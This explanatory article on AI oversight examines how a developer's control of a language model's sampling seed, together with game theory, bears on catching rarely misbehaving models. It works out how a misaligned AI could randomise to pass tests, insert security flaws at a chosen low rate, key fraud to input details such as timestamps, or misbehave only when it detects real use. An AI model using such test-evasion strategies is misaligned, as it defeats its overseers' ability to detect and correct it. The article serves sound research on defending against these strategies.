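# Developer control over a language model's sampling randomness as a safety measure

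## Who supplies the randomness in a language model's choices

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, and separate software picks one using a random number. Whoever runs the model also runs that software, and so supplies the random numbers and can record and reuse them.

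Who supplies the randomness matters for safety because a model might behave well nearly always but do something forbidden too rarely for testing to catch. If those occasions depend on randomness that the developer supplies, the developer may be able to predict them. Whether this helps depends on whether the model can find unpredictability elsewhere, such as in the text it receives.

### How a token gets picked

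Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents act differently from one run to the next, use the example of a customer-support agent. (An agent is a model whose output a program turns into actions, such as looking up an order.) The text so far reads "refund order please", and in their simplified version the model has four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action. The model gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

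p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. With the scores held the same, three temperatures give these probabilities:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
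| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely option, and raising the temperature spreads it more evenly. In this example, that increases the chance of denying the request from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen, without any change to the model. Whoever sets the temperature therefore influences how often the model produces unlikely outputs.

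The sampler is the part of the serving software that picks each token. In the textbook version, it lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. Suppose that at some decisive step a harmless token has probability 0.98 and a harmful one has probability 0.02. The harmless token occupies the line from 0 up to 0.98 and the harmful token occupies the rest, so the sampler picks the harmful token if it draws 0.985 and the harmless one if it draws any number below 0.98.

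The draw comes from a pseudorandom generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to produce numbers that look random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, which are divided by 16 to get draws of 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Starting from 7 again gives the same draws in the same order. Real generators use far larger numbers, but they also compute every draw from a starting number, called the seed. A person who knows the seed can therefore work out ahead of time that the draw at the decisive step will be 0.985, and if they also know the probabilities at that step, they know that the harmful token is coming. Someone who knows only the probabilities can tell only that the harmful token has a one-in-fifty chance.

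*Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function that takes a number between 0 and 1. Once these numbers are fixed, the model is a deterministic function from input text to output text.

Most modern serving software uses a different method, the Gumbel-max trick, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe in *DiFR*. The seed generates one noise value for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the scores, and picks the token with the highest total. The odds are the same as with the line, and the seed determines the outcome just as fully. When a checker in their experiments reran a provider's work with the same seed, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The rest differed because of small rounding differences in the serving systems, which Yuan, Li and colleagues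 (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace to the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

A developer can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the sampler take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding). Hydari and Iqbal note that this can make text repetitive. It also does not prevent misconduct when a particular input makes that misconduct the most probable continuation. A milder setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the others. With the total at 0.95, the harmful token in the example could never be chosen. But top-p removes only tokens that are improbable at their own step, and a rare action can also follow from a series of ordinary choices. For example, if a model chooses between two equally likely synonyms thirteen times in a row, each possible sequence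 has a probability of 1 in 8,192.

### Who holds the settings

Customers who use a model over the internet used to have some of this control. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (November 2023) introduced a setting that let them choose the seed and promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". Microsoft, which offers a similar setting, warns that responses to identical requests with the same seed still commonly vary somewhat.

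The recent trend is for companies to withdraw these controls from customers. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that the company has deprecated the seed setting in one of its interfaces and left it out of another. An error message posted in a second thread, *GPT-5 models*, shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature and top-p settings that customers send. The forum posts are thin evidence about company policy, but the trend hardly matters for safety, because a company that runs its own model controls the sampler whether or not customers can change the settings. If anyone can download a model's weights, whoever downloads them controls the sampler.

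The sampler alone can also change a model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the sampler from picking the most probable tokens. Nobody caught it for weeks, and the service sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

### Three ways of running the model again

Control of the seed gives a developer a choice of reruns, and they answer different questions.

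A replay runs the model again on the same input with the same seed, which should produce the same output. Hydari and Iqbal argue this token by token. The same text gives the same probabilities and the same generator state gives the same draw, so the sampler picks the same token. That token is added to the text, the generator advances one step, and the argument repeats. For an agent, "the same input" has to include everything its tools returned, because fixing the seed does not stop a web page or database from changing. Replaying a run shows what this seed produces on this input, but not how probable that output was. In the worked example, a replay produces the harmful token every time, and it would do the same if that token's probability had been 0.9.

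Resampling runs the model again on the same input with a new seed, which draws again from the same probabilities. A thousand resamples of the example would yield the harmful token about twenty times, which gives an estimate of its probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that an output sampled for a given query shows the behaviour in question. They find that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including queries that the model refuses on most attempts.

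An edited rerun runs the model again after changing one part of the input, to see whether the conduct changes. If the harmful action disappears once somebody deletes a sentence about an audit, the conduct seems to have depended on that sentence. Here too, it helps to keep the randomness the same in both runs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) use this method to compare models. They give two models the same prompt and the same noise values, so that chance favors neither, and attribute any difference in the results to the models. The same reasoning applies when the prompt changes instead of the model.

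Rerunning an edited input once with the old seed can make a slight influence look like the whole cause. Suppose an edit raises the harmless token's probability from 0.98 to 0.99. A draw of 0.985, which led to misconduct before the edit, now selects the harmless token. The misconduct disappears, although the edit only reduced its probability from 2% to 1%. Measuring the size of the influence requires resampling on both versions of the input.

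### One case in ten thousand

A rare violation is a forbidden action that a model takes in only a small share of the cases where it could. If that share is one in ten thousand, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of finding no violations, and it takes about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At the same rate, a billion queries would produce about 100,000 violations.

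Rates of this order occur in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that one fault of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they call calculator hacking, appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 responses they checked after release. Their forecast, fixed before they looked at the figures from real use, was 1.7 per 100,000. They also estimate that they could detect a new kind of misconduct at a rate of about 3 in 100,000. Most tests could not detect misconduct at a rate of one in ten thousand, but a developer with enough real traffic to examine could, provided the automated grader recognises it.

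Two quite different models can have the same average violation rate. In one, every query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a violation, and the random draw determines which queries do. In the other, one query in 10,000 always produces a violation and the rest never do. Running each query once cannot distinguish these models. Resampling can, if the developer happens to have the query that always produces a violation in the second model, because its elicitation probability is 0.0001 in the first model and 1 in the second.

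In both models, something must select the one case. The weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in every run. Numerical noise aside, the output depends only on the weights, the input and the seed, so whatever sets the ten-thousandth case apart must be in the input or the seed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the limits of testing, makes this point by definition, counting the seed as part of the input.

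A model can violate its rules rarely just because it is faulty. The harder case is a model that would keep its violations rare to escape notice. Such a model may need a source of randomness, because an agent that cannot tell a test from the real task has to act with the same odds in both. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a deployment setting of this kind. The question is where the model would get that randomness.

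### Whose dice

Game theorists often assume that an AI has private randomness, meaning random draws that it can use and its overseer can neither predict nor reproduce. For example, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that another party can simulate before dealing with it, and allows that the AI might have a source of randomness the simulation cannot predict.

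One view is that a language model has no randomness of its own, because the developer supplies it. When the model leaves a choice to the sampler, a random number generator seeded by the developer determines the result. The developer can run the model in a closed environment with the input and seed that the real run will use, so the test gives the same result as the real run. The developer can also store the seeds and replay anything suspicious afterwards. On this view, a strategy of misbehaving only on rare, random occasions fails, because it depends on randomness that the developer controls.

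Without the seed, the overseer has to rely on repeated sampling. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that an examinee that cannot tell two inputs apart, and guesses at random, passes m checks on each of them with probability at most 4 to the power −m, which is under one in a thousand after five rounds. Rare violations take far more repetition to detect. If each resample has a one in ten thousand chance of exposing the violation, the overseer again needs the 30,000 runs, this time for every suspect input.

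The opposing view is that inputs vary enough to supply the randomness themselves. For example, a support agent could issue a fraudulent refund only when the milliseconds in the message's timestamp read 417 and the order number ends in 3. If those digits are evenly spread, that would happen once in ten thousand messages, whatever the seed. Roger (2025), in *Project*, a research note from Anthropic, observes that real inputs contain millisecond-precise timestamps and says he would not be shocked if carefully chosen ones set off bad behaviour. That is a guess about accidental triggers, and he gives no example of a model using them on purpose. However, people already use inputs to give models randomness for harmless purposes. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a random string and tells it to base any random choice on the string's contents.

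Fixing the seed does nothing against the rule about timestamps, and resampling ordinary messages never turns up a violation. But if the logs include the full message, the developer can reproduce the fraud by replaying it, and a rerun with 417 changed to 418 removes the fraud. The developer cannot foresee the fraud before the message arrives without also setting the clock and assigning the order numbers. The two sides therefore disagree less about the sampler, which the developer plainly controls, than about how much of the input an overseer can know or choose before the model acts on it.

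## Why misbehaving only rarely takes a coin the overseer cannot see

Controlling the seed helps a developer only if a misbehaving model benefits from random draws. Game theory gives two reasons why it might. An opponent can exploit a predictable pattern, and an agent that cannot tell repeated situations apart can vary its behavior only by chance.

### The inspector and the truckload of waste

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. The field began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Michael Maschler generalised the analysis in 1966, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus,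 Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. In much of this work, inspections are scarce and the inspector has to ration them.

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, give the example of a firm that has two days to get rid of one truckload of toxic waste. Legal disposal costs the firm 1/2. Dumping the waste in the river costs nothing if nobody is watching and 1 if an inspector is. The inspector has enough staff to watch on only one day, and the firm learns at once if he has used up his inspection. The table gives the firm's cost, which is also the inspector's gain.

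| | Firm dumps on day one | Firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector watches on day one | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector holds back | 0 | 1/2 |

The right-hand column shows what happens on day two. If the inspector has already used his inspection, the firm can dump without being caught. If he hasn't, he will be at the river on day two, and the firm pays for legal disposal.

An inspector who always watches on the same day gains nothing, because the firm dumps on the other day. Suppose he watches on day one with probability p. Dumping on day one then costs the firm p on average, and waiting costs it (1 − p)/2. The firm will pick whichever is cheaper, so the inspector does best by making the two equal, which happens at p = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the firm dumps on day one with probability 1/3, and its expected cost is 1/3. On average, in nine such games, the inspector catches the firm once, the firm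 pays for legal disposal four times, and it gets away with dumping four times.

Maschler let the inspector announce his odds in advance. Here the announcement does not hurt him, because at odds of one third the firm expects to pay the same whatever it does. But he must keep the draw itself secret, and so must the firm. If the inspector could see the firm's coin land, he would watch on day one exactly when the firm was about to dump, and the firm's expected cost would double from 1/3 to 2/3. The firm would then do better to always wait and pay 1/2. Keeping its draw secret is therefore worth 1/6 to the firm, the difference between 1/2 and 1/3.

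This reason to randomise applies only when inspections are scarce. If the inspector had enough staff for both days, the firm would have to use legal disposal, and flipping a coin would not help it. Randomising would likewise not help a model whose developer checks every run and recognises any violation.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetfulness can give an agent a reason to randomise even when it has no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

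Under a pure strategy, the driver must do the same thing at both intersections. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never exits, so no pure strategy gets him home. If he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel another quarter, for an average payoff of 1.25. His best strategy is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which raises the average to 4/3.

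The driver has to toss the coin again at each intersection. If he tosses it once in the bar and follows the result all the way, he is using a mixed strategy. He then gets either 0 or 1, so his average payoff cannot exceed 1. Tossing again at each intersection is a behavioural strategy, and it can produce "continue, then exit", which no pure strategy can.

Piccione and Rubinstein repeat John Isbell's 1957 proof that tossing a coin afresh at each decision can beat every fixed rule only when the same situation can come up more than once along a single path. Other kinds of forgetting do not make a coin necessary. A driver who has forgotten which way he turned earlier, but knows that this is his second intersection, can do just as well with a fixed rule. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that a lone agent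 with perfect recall never gains by randomising. Any random plan is an average over fixed plans, and the best of those is at least as good as the average.

They also treat many copies of one program as a single forgetful player. Their example is a recommendation system that runs separately on many people's phones. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the operator learns very little, so each copy should randomise. A language model that handles many separate conversations is in a similar position.

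The driver might not stick to his plan. If he exits with probability 1/3, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first. So when he finds himself at an intersection, he should think it 60% likely to be the first. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if he now recalculates the best odds for the rest of the trip, he will want to exit with probability 2/3, which they call a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency.

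The conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the turn in front of him and assumes that he follows the plan at the other intersection. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to change his mind. This matters for AI because Chen and colleagues assume an agent that sticks to its best advance plan in this way.

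### Nine tests and one real task

In Chen and colleagues' model, a developer has an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The developer runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy the AI on one real task. Every test offers the same choice between a good action and a bad one as the real task, and the AI cannot tell any of the tests or the real task apart. It knows the rules, including the number of tests and the record the developer requires, but it remembers nothing from one run to the next. The developer can easily arrange this in software by starting every run from the same saved state.

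An aligned AI always takes the good action. A misaligned AI gets R for the bad action on the real task, −1 for the good action on the real task, and 0 if the developer never deploys it. Its actions in tests affect its payoff only by influencing whether the developer deploys it. The −1 is deliberately pessimistic because it means this AI would rather not be deployed than take the good action on the real task. The payoffs need not describe real desires. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that such an analysis applies to any system that behaves as if it reasoned strategically.

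Because all the runs look alike, the misaligned AI has only one thing to choose, the probability g of taking the good action. Suppose the developer deploys it only if its record is clean. It passes all N tests with probability g^N, so its expected payoff is

g^N × [(1 − g)R − g]

Raising g makes the AI more likely to pass but makes passing worth less. Setting the derivative to zero gives N[R − (R + 1)g] = (R + 1)g, so the best choice is

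g = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1))

With nine tests and R = 9, that is 81/100.

| Probability of the good action | Chance of passing nine tests | Average payoff on the real task | Expected payoff overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.008 |
| 0.7 | 4.0% | 2 | 0.081 |
| 0.81 | 15.0% | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 38.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | −1 | −1 |

The top and bottom rows are the two pure strategies, and neither earns more than 0. An AI has to randomise to earn more, and even then the tests catch it 85% of the time. The chance that it both passes the tests and takes the bad action on the real task is just under 3%.

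Kovařík and colleagues use a similar model to show how a rate much lower than 19% can arise. In their example, a developer tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The misaligned assistant gains 1 each time it slips a security flaw into real code and loses nothing by writing secure code. Its best rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it introduces about ten flaws over the 10,000 uses.

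A clean test record is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned assistant can choose how often to misbehave. If a developer initially puts the probability of misalignment at 50% and assumes that a misaligned assistant would misbehave at a fixed rate of 1%, 1,000 clean tests lower that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. If the assistant instead picks its rate with the tests in mind, the probability after the same 1,000 clean tests is still about 27%.

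### One seed for all the runs

These calculations treat the runs as independent. Chen and colleagues say that an agent that forgets must randomise independently each time, because it cannot recall the results of earlier draws. This is right if every run gets its own randomness, but the developer supplies a language model's random draws and can give the nine tests and the real task the same seed.

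With a shared seed, every run repeats the first. With probability g, the AI takes the good action in all ten runs, so it passes the tests, does the job properly and gets −1. Otherwise it takes the bad action in the first test and gets 0. Its expected payoff is therefore −g, which is never above 0. Choosing g = 0.81 gives an expected payoff of −0.81, compared with 0.135 when the draws are independent.

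The shared seed turns a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, as if the driver had tossed his coin once in the bar. A misaligned AI that understood this would do best to always take the bad action, which exposes it in the first test. One test with the real task's seed is enough, so the developer does not need nine tests or an estimate of the AI's probabilities.

The developer has to reuse the seed, not just record it. If each run gets a different seed, the runs are independent again and the AI can expect 0.135, even if the developer records every seed. The developer could use the record to replay the bad action afterwards, but it would not have prevented the action.

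A shared seed can also help a forgetful agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a mixed strategy requires the agent to coordinate its choices, which amounts to a form of memory. They imagine a footballer who picks a side for a penalty before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first pick. She can score only if the two picks agree. They clash half the time if she tosses a separate fair coin for each, but always agree if she uses one toss for both, and the goalkeeper still has to guess. Similarly, a model that could do harm only if several of its runs acted together would benefit from a shared seed, as long as the developer did not look at the result first.

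### What more tests achieve

When the runs are independent, the developer's other option is to add tests. Chen and colleagues find that this can have two effects. One is screening, in which the tests expose a misaligned AI before deployment. The other is disciplining, in which a misaligned AI that passes the tests still behaves well much of the time because it cannot tell that they are over.

With enough tests, screening can become nearly perfect. In the worked example, a misaligned AI will never take the good action more than 90% of the time, because beyond that point deployment has negative value for it. Its chance of passing every test therefore falls from 15% with nine tests to about 4.6% with 20 and 0.2% with 50.

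This assumes that the AI loses something by behaving well. Kovařík and colleagues' coding assistant loses nothing, so it can respond to more tests by misbehaving less often. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the rate of misbehaviour that is best for it drops to about 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of flaws in 10,000 uses drops from ten to one, but its chance of passing stays at 37%. More tests therefore make this assistant less harmful but no easier to catch. If the AI prefers doing the job properly to not being in use, enough tests make it behave perfectly. For example, with payoffs of 9 for the bad action and 1 for the good one, eight tests are enough.

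Whether a developer should want screening or disciplining depends on the stakes. Suppose a good action on the real task is worth 1 to the developer and a bad one is worth −1. Deploying even a misaligned AI is then worthwhile if it behaves well more than half the time, and in the worked example the AI will accept having to behave well up to 90% of the time. So the developer can announce a slightly lenient rule and deploy any AI that takes the good action in at least, say, 89% of a very large number of tests. The misaligned AI's best response is to stay just above the cutoff. It then nearly always passes and behaves well about 89% of the time on the real task, which is worth about 0.78 to the developer, compared with 0 under perfect screening, which would never deploy this AI.

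The lenient rule works only if the developer can commit to it. An AI that behaves well 89% of the time is worth deploying, so a developer who believed that figure would deploy it even after a bad test record. An AI that expected this would have no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment the developer can do no better than perfect screening. Screening still works without commitment because refusing to deploy an AI after a bad action is in the developer's interest anyway.

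Commitment matters even more if the AI remembers its tests. The developer can then hide the real task by randomising the number of tests. If that number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and one bad action rules out deployment, a misaligned AI does best to take the bad action immediately, which succeeds one time in a hundred. Here the AI uses a pure strategy and only the developer randomises. But the developer must commit to deploying the AI after the randomly chosen number of tests, even if that number is zero. Without that commitment, the tests are useless. In the last possible episode, the AI knows that the task is real. A misaligned AI can have a clean record up to that point just as an aligned one can, so a developer who distrusted the AI at the start has learned nothing and will refuse to deploy it.

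All of this assumes that the developer can recognise a bad action. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI with a third option, misbehaviour that serves its aims less well than open misbehaviour but that the developer cannot distinguish from good work. A misaligned AI would always choose this option over behaving well, and no number of tests would reveal it.

### Finding the best odds

When an agent faces only one kind of situation, finding the best odds takes one line of calculus. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) studies larger "simulation problems", in which a developer tests an agent in several scenarios and then uses it for several rounds. A self-driving car might face tests in the city, on the highway and off-road. The agent might behave perfectly off-road to keep its chance of misbehaving in the city.

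Finding the best strategy in decision problems with imperfect recall is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. One study compared methods on 61 problems, including simulation problems, privacy puzzles and randomly generated problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points in the decision tree. Methods that improve a strategy step by step handled much larger problems. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, solved a simulation problem with four million points in about 12 minutes, while a variant took seven minutes and ordinary gradient descent took 45.

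Step-by-step methods can get stuck on a poor strategy, and the researchers construct examples where they do. But in the reported simulation problems where the Gurobi solver finished, the step-by-step methods found equally good strategies, so an overseer should not rely on the mathematics being too hard for a model. However, these programs started with a complete description of the tests and payoffs, which a model in the middle of a task would have to guess.

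### When the runs do not look identical

These results assume that the tests and the real task look identical to the AI. Because the AI cannot tell them apart, it needs a coin to misbehave only rarely. A shared seed can take the coin away only because the inputs are identical.

Chen and colleagues relax the assumption by giving the AI a sometimes-wrong clue in each run about whether it is a test or the real task. Suppose the clue is right 90% of the time, R is still 9, and the developer runs 99 tests. Without clues, a misaligned AI would pass all the tests about once in 90,000 attempts. With clues, its best strategy is to always take the good action when the clue points to a test, and to take it 79% of the time when the clue points to the real task. It then passes all 99 tests about 12% of the time.

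Noisy clues help the AI a lot, but it still needs a coin for the runs that look real. If those runs all share a seed, they all come out the same way. About ten of them will be tests, so the AI's best expected payoff falls from about 0.11 to about 0.0002. Chen and colleagues prove that, even without a shared seed, the chance of passing shrinks towards zero as the developer adds tests, provided that every clue the AI could see on the real task also appears in tests at some minimum rate.

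Kovařík and colleagues discuss an AI that sometimes sees unmistakable proof, never present in tests, that it is in real use. It can take the good action in every test and every doubtful case, and misbehave only when the proof appears. With payoffs of 9 and −1, this is profitable if more than one real task in ten contains such proof. If the AI loses nothing by behaving well, any share above zero is enough. Adding tests makes no difference to this strategy, and neither does fixing the seed, as with the rule about timestamps.

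## What an overseer gains from knowing the draw and not only the odds

An overseer who checks an agent before dealing with it might learn what the agent is about to do, or only how likely each action is. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study an overseer who can give up some utility to learn the action itself. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) call this pure-strategy simulation and compare it with mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probabilities.

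Their simplest example is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third. An opponent with mixed-strategy simulation learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help. An opponent with pure-strategy simulation learns the robot's next move and so wins every round. The two kinds of simulation become equally informative if the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots that each play a single move. The chosen robot plays its move with probability one, so an opponent who learns the odds also learns the move.

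Neither paper deals with the seeds of language models, so applying the distinction to them is an interpretation. Replaying the real input with the seed that the real run will use shows the action the model will take, as pure-strategy simulation does. Resampling that input estimates the odds of each action, so it is a rougher version of mixed-strategy simulation. The single-move robots resemble a model whose misconduct depends only on its input, such as the support agent that commits fraud when the timestamp reads 417. If an overseer resamples any given message, that agent commits fraud either every time or never.

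### Paying to see the action

The main example in the 2024 paper is a trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If it cooperates, they split the profit. If it defects, it keeps her money. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts the robot | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
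| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot check the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing. In AI oversight, Alice corresponds to a developer deciding whether to let a model act, and the robot to a model that would gain by misbehaving.

Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn what the robot will do. If she checked every time, Bob would always send a cooperative robot. Alice would then save money by not checking, and Bob would go back to cheating. So in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, both randomise.

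A check saves Alice 100 whenever the robot was about to defect. If the robot defects with probability d, a check is worth 100d on average. Alice is indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals the check's cost of 2, so d = 2%. Bob gets 20 from a cooperative robot and 100 from a defecting one that Alice fails to check, so he is indifferent between the two when she checks 80% of the time. At these rates, Alice averages 17.6, Bob averages 20, and 0.4% of deals end in theft.

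In a similar game in the 2023 paper, a check costs 7, the agent defects 7% of the time, and the overseer checks five times in six. Kovařík and colleagues point out that lowering the cost of a check does not lead the overseer to check more often. Her rate of checking depends on the agent's payoffs, which have not changed. Instead, the agent defects less often. In Alice's game, the defection rate is the cost of a check divided by 100, so if a check cost 0.01 instead of 2, the robot would defect once in ten thousand deals.

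They also prove more generally that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, a check that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any available without it. The two sides may not reach that equilibrium, however. The trust game still has another one in which Bob nearly always cheats and Alice walks out without checking.

### Paying to see only the odds

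Suppose instead that Alice's 2 buys her only the robot's odds. Bob can now replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice will see the 1% risk, but trusting the robot is still worth 18.8 to her on average, so she trusts it. In general, trusting a robot that cooperates with probability q is worth

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

At q = 85%, Alice earns back, on average, just the 2 she paid. But Bob can set q lower, because by the time Alice knows the odds, she has already spent the money and can't get it back. She will trust any robot for which 120q − 100 is at least zero, so the cooperation rate can be as low as 100/120, or about 83.3%. At that rate, Bob averages 33.3 when Alice trusts the robot, compared with 20 from a robot that always cooperates.

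This makes checking pointless. Bob has no reason to send a robot more reliable than the 83.3% one, because it is at least as good for him whatever Alice does. Trusting that robot earns Alice nothing on average, so paying for a check leaves her 2 behind. She stops checking, Bob sends a robot that always defects, and she walks out, just as she did when she had no way to check.

Seeing the action prevents this because it makes even a little cheating bad for Bob. If Alice sees only the robot's odds and trusts it, each extra percentage point of defection raises Bob's payoff by 0.8, up to the cutoff. If she sees the action, each extra point lowers his payoff by 0.2, because she walks out exactly when the robot would have defected.

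The table uses the same payoffs to show how much Alice gains from knowing the draw. It gives her average earnings, before the cost of any check, when she knows only a robot's odds and when she also knows its next action.

| Robot's cooperation rate | Alice knows the odds | Alice knows the draw | Value of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 19.988 | 19.998 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 19.8 | 1 |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 10 |
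| 83.3% | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Knowing the draw is most valuable at 83.3%, where Alice would be undecided if she knew only the odds. For a robot she would trust anyway, it is worth the probability of defection times the loss she avoids. If the robot steals in one of every ten thousand deals, that is $10 per deal. A developer facing rare violations would therefore benefit from a replay if it costs very little or if a single violation could do great damage.

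### When the overseer can trust a little less

Learning the odds becomes useful again if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. In a second version of the game, she can secretly register the business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Under this partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses only 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot cannot tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially.

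If q is the cooperation rate, partial trust is worth 35q − 25 to Alice, and full trust is still worth 120q − 100. The two are equal at q = 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper prints 88.3%). If Bob lets the rate fall below that, an Alice who checks will switch to partial trust, and his average payoff will drop from 29.4 to about 11.8. So he keeps the rate at 88.2%. Trusting a robot that cooperates at this rate is worth 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the payoff she gives up to check.

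If Bob always sent the same robot, Alice would still have no reason to check, because she could work out its odds anyway. In equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice checks 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. The next table compares this with the equilibrium of the same game when a check, also costing 2, reveals the robot's action.

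| | Check reveals the draw | Check reveals the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deals that Alice checks | 80% | 31% |
| Chance that the robot would defect | 2% | 18.8% |
| Share of deals that end in theft | 0.4% | 16.3% |
| Alice's average payoff | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| Bob's average payoff | 20 | 17.2 |
| Chance of defection if checks are almost free | Near 0% | 11.8% |

About four fifths of the thefts in the right-hand column happen under partial trust, where Alice loses less. The bottom row, which is more important for oversight, shows that cheaper checks bring defection down towards zero if they reveal the draw, but if they reveal only the odds, the robot keeps defecting 11.8% of the time because Alice sees that risk and still finds the deal worth taking.

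A strategic agent whose overseer sees only its odds will therefore tend to misbehave about as often as the overseer will tolerate. That rate depends on the stakes. If Alice lost about 100,000 instead of 100 from a theft under full trust, and her other payoffs stayed the same, the rate she would tolerate would fall from 11.8% to about 0.01%.

Partial trust helps only if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratios are 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If partial trust instead halved both her gain and her loss, the cutoff would stay at 83.3% and checking would again be useless. Bob must also value full trust enough that he would not rather settle for partial trust and cheat more.

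The robot must also not know how much Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the agent sees the overseer's choice before it acts, letting the overseer learn the odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. If the robot could recognise partial trust, it could always defect in response. Alice would then do better to walk out than to trust it partially, which leaves her with the two options of the original game. For the same reason, a spending limit on a support agent might fail as a form of partial trust if the model can read the limit in its instructions.

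The paper identifies one other type of game in which learning the odds helps. In these games, the players must first pick the same project and then decide whether to trust each other, and Alice can use a check to learn which project Bob's robot will pick. Determining whether learning the odds helps is NP-hard in general, so there is no simple rule for other games.

### Testing without a fixed seed

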